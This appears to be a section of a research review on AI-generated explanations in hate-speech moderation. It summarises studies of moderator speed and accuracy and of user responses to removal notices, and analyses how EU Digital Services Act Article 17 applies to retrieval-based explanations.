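In 2024, Calabrese and colleagues tested whether explanations make professional moderators faster. Each of 25 Snapchat moderators judged 2,400 posts: 800 without an explanation, 800 with a generic one and 800 with a structured one. The generic explanations were standard descriptions of the rule the post supposedly broke. The structured ones tagged words in the post. In "immigrants are parasites", for example, "immigrants" would be tagged as the target and "are parasites" as a dehumanizing comparison. The order of the three conditions varied between moderators.

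The researchers used tags based on human annotations, because the best model available made too many mistakes. They then added errors on purpose. A tenth of the posts were harmless but had explanations that presented them as violations, and another tenth were hateful but had wrong explanations.

Moderators spent an average of 18.14 seconds on a post. Structured explanations saved 1.34 seconds, or 7.4 percent, which would come to about 35 minutes in eight hours of reviewing. Generic explanations made no measurable difference. With structured explanations, nine moderators became faster, 13 showed no clear change and three became slower. The three who became slower had all seen the structured explanations first, when the posts were still unfamiliar.

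Neither kind of explanation significantly changed the moderators' accuracy, even on the harmless posts. This is fairly good evidence that experienced moderators can resist a bad explanation of a false alarm. However, these explanations were tags and stock descriptions. A language model's argument, written to fit the post and backed by official sources, may be harder to resist.

*Hate Explained* (Carvallo, Mendoza and colleagues, 2025), a workshop paper, extended this work with 100 people recruited through the crowdsourcing platform Clickworker. Each person judged about 63 posts from the *Latent Hatred* collection. In some conditions, a model trained on tags from GPT-4o highlighted either words expressing hateful intent, such as a threat or an insult, or words naming a group. Other conditions showed a classifier's confidence. Each kind of help had a random version as a control.

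| What participants saw | Accuracy | Seconds per post | Helpfulness of highlights (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the post | 67% | 27.0 | – |
| Intent highlighted | 79% | 33.3 | 3.81 |
| Random version of intent highlights | 66% | 38.3 | 2.69 |
| Groups highlighted | 68% | 34.1 | 3.46 |
| Random version of group highlights | 64% | 39.5 | 2.54 |
| Classifier's confidence | 71% | 31.8 | – |
| Random confidence | 67% | 33.7 | – |

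Highlighting intent raised accuracy by 12 percentage points but added about six seconds per post. Highlighting groups made almost no difference to accuracy, although participants rated those highlights as fairly helpful. The posts in that condition may have been harder, since the classifier was also less accurate on them. Participants gave real and random confidence scores nearly the same rating, 3.08 and 3.12 out of 5, so they probably couldn't tell them apart. PEACE 2.0 shows moderators a similar confidence score.

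The crowd workers became slower and more accurate, while the Snapchat moderators became faster but no more accurate. One likely reason is that professionals already know the policy, so tags mainly save them reading time.

Tags also have an advantage when the classifier raises a false alarm. A good intent tagger would mark nothing in "I live with two Muslims", and the moderator would see from the missing tag that the post contains no attack.

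Neither study tested explanations based on retrieved documents, but the timings suggest that moderators with a long queue could check the sources for only a few difficult posts. At an ordinary reading speed of about 240 words per minute, a 40-word explanation takes 10 seconds to read, and three passages totaling 300 words take 75 seconds. That is about four times as long as the Snapchat moderators spent on a whole post.

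### How users respond to removals

*Who Should Set the Standards?* (2025) summarizes earlier research which found that users are more likely to consider a removal fair if they know the platform's rules or are told the reason for it. Longer explanations may not be better, though. *Who, Why, and How* (Zhou, Young and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 11.8 million moderation notices on Reddit from 2021 to 2025 and what the recipients did next. It estimated how likely each user was to post much less (self-censorship), to keep breaking the rules (resistance) or to do neither (compliance).

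Longer and more elaborate notices were associated with more resistance. This association was nearly five times as strong for notices about harmful or illegal content as for notices about account problems, such as an account being too new. Notices that gave causal reasons were associated with less resistance overall. A short notice that states the reason may therefore work better than one that adds a summary of UN reports.

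This is weak evidence about hate speech, because only about 1 percent of the notices concerned harmful or illegal content. The study was also observational, and moderators may write longer notices to users who are already causing trouble. Resistance was close to zero for most users.

Compliance is also the wrong goal when the removal was a mistake, since a user who keeps posting but never mentions Muslims again would count as compliant. Appeals would be more informative, but Zhou and colleagues did not measure them. An experiment could randomly give users the rule alone, the rule with a reason, or both with retrieved documents, and count appeals separately for correct and mistaken removals. A good explanation should reduce appeals against correct removals but not against mistaken ones. If both fell equally, the explanation would only be making people give up.

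### What Article 17 requires

Article 17 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires hosting services to give affected users a "clear and specific statement of reasons" when they restrict content or accounts because of illegal content or a breach of the service's terms. Restrictions include removing a post, showing it to fewer people and suspending an account. If a classifier flags a post but a moderator leaves it up unrestricted, the platform doesn't have to give the user a statement.

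The statement must contain at least:

- the restriction and, where relevant, its duration and the territory it covers
- "the facts and circumstances relied on in taking the decision", including, where relevant, whether the decision followed a user's report or the platform's own investigation
- where applicable, the use of automated means in taking the decision, including whether they detected the content
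- the legal or contractual ground, with an explanation of why the content is illegal or breaks the terms on that ground
- the options for redress, such as an internal complaint, an out-of-court settlement body or a court

The information must be as precise and specific as reasonably possible and must reasonably allow the user to seek redress. Husovec (2024), in *Principles of the Digital Services Act*, notes that the article does not prohibit an automated system from issuing the statement, and expects larger platforms to automate the process.

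The explanation of "I live with two Muslims" would fall short of these requirements. It doesn't mention automation or redress, and its evidence, a survey of harassment, isn't a legal or contractual ground. A UN report that defines hate speech would provide such a ground only if the platform's terms adopted that definition. Some systems that retrieve the platform's own policy come closer to meeting the requirements because they can identify the rule.

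The article also leaves a gap that matters for PEACE 2.0. It requires platforms to disclose automated means used "in taking the decision", but it doesn't expressly mention those used to write the statement. A platform could truthfully report that a classifier detected the post without mentioning that a language model wrote the reasons. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) notes that Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of an AI system's role in a decision. But Article 86 covers only certain decisions based on high-risk systems, which probably excludes most content moderation.

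The Digital Services Act also gives auditors some information. Article 15 requires annual reports on moderation, with exceptions for smaller companies, which must include indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of automated tools. It doesn't require separate error rates for posts about different groups, so the 0.8 percent in the example above could conceal the problem. Online platforms must also submit their statements of reasons to a public database. This database doesn't contain the moderated content, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, so an auditor can't use it to rerun the classifier or check whether a post was harmless. The database's categories are another obstacle, since *Towards More Granular Reasoning* (2026) found that they overlap and seem to match platforms' own rules poorly.

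### Whether retrieved documents are facts relied on

The classifier in PEACE 2.0 never receives the retrieved documents, so whether a platform could list them among the "facts and circumstances relied on" depends on how one reads Article 17.

On a strict reading, a fact counts only if it contributed to the decision. The words "relied on in taking the decision" support this reading, as do the article's examples, which concern how the decision came about. The Commission's FAQ refers in one place to facts and circumstances "that led to the moderation decision(s)". *Beschwerde Moderationsentscheidungen gegen Facebook Art. 17 und 24 DSA* (2025), a complaint against Facebook by the German civil rights organization Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte, similarly describes the requirement as covering the factual background that led to the decision. If the platform removes a post automatically because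 of the classifier's label, documents the classifier never received don't count on this reading.

On a broader reading, the facts relied on include any that the platform offers in support of its decision. The platform makes the decision, not the classifier, and the statement is meant to help the user seek redress. A document that supports the removal gives the user something to contest, whether or not it influenced the label. A looser phrase in the FAQ, "the facts and circumstances around which the content moderation decision was taken", also fits this reading, but the FAQ doesn't address documents that a system retrieves after assigning a label.

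The strict reading is more convincing. Article 17 already has a separate place for justifications, in the explanation of why the content is illegal or breaks the terms. The form for submitting statements to the database, described in the European Commission's *API and Schema*, also has one required field for the facts relied on and another for the explanation. If any supporting document counted as a fact relied on, a platform could search for one after every removal, and the requirement would reveal little about how the platform reached its decision.

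The answer may change when a person makes the decision. A moderator has relied on a retrieved report if they learn from it what a coded phrase means and then remove the post, but not if they had already decided before opening it. Displaying the passages on the screen doesn't show that the moderator relied on them, so the platform would need a record of what the moderator consulted.

When a post is removed automatically, the safest approach is to list the classifier's label as a fact relied on and include the retrieved documents only in the explanation. There, they can help show why the post breaks the named rule without implying that they influenced the classifier.

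### What retrieved evidence can add

The best argument for evidence-grounded explanations is that readers can check the sources. A user or moderator can open a cited survey on harassment, see which countries it covered and notice that it isn't about people who mention their roommates. They couldn't do this if the language model had made the same claim from its training data alone.

Retrieval is also most useful for the posts moderators find hardest to judge. The Snapchat moderators reported that they usually felt unsure about a post because of slang, unknown words or symbols, or missing cultural context. Calabrese and colleagues suggest that adding written explanations to structured ones could make moderators more accurate on complex posts, though not faster. Retrieved documents could supply some of the missing context for the post about the swimming pool. The post about living with two Muslims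 needs no added context, so a tool could keep the documents hidden until a moderator asks for them.

A specific justification also gives a user more to contest in an appeal than a bare label does. The user can quote the explanation's claim about singling people out and show why it doesn't fit the post. Article 20 gives users of larger online platforms at least six months to complain free of charge, and qualified staff must supervise the platform's decision on the complaint. The person handling the appeal could judge the post before reading the explanation, to avoid being swayed by it.

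These benefits don't require anyone to believe that the explanation describes how the classifier works. A short notice could prevent that misunderstanding by stating who wrote the text and what information the writer had:

> A classifier labeled this post as hateful, and the platform removed it automatically. A separate language model wrote this explanation using the post, the label, its probability and a summary of three documents. The classifier did not use the documents. The language model had no information about which words led to the label.

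If a moderator confirmed the removal, the notice should mention that too, and whether the moderator had the explanation at the time.

Research on removals has found little sign that users distrust text written by a machine. On Reddit, notices from bots were associated with higher compliance than notices from human moderators, although more than half of the bots' notices concerned routine account problems. The earlier research summarized in *Who Should Set the Standards?* found no significant difference between explanations from bots and from people.

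Moderators may still ignore or misunderstand the notice, just as participants in the workshop study rated real and random confidence scores the same. A developer could test this by asking moderators, after they read the notice, whether the classifier would flag "Muslims opened a bakery in this town". Developers and auditors need more detail than the notice contains, so the platform should also store the classifier version, the retrieved passages, the summary and the full prompt so that they can rerun each step.
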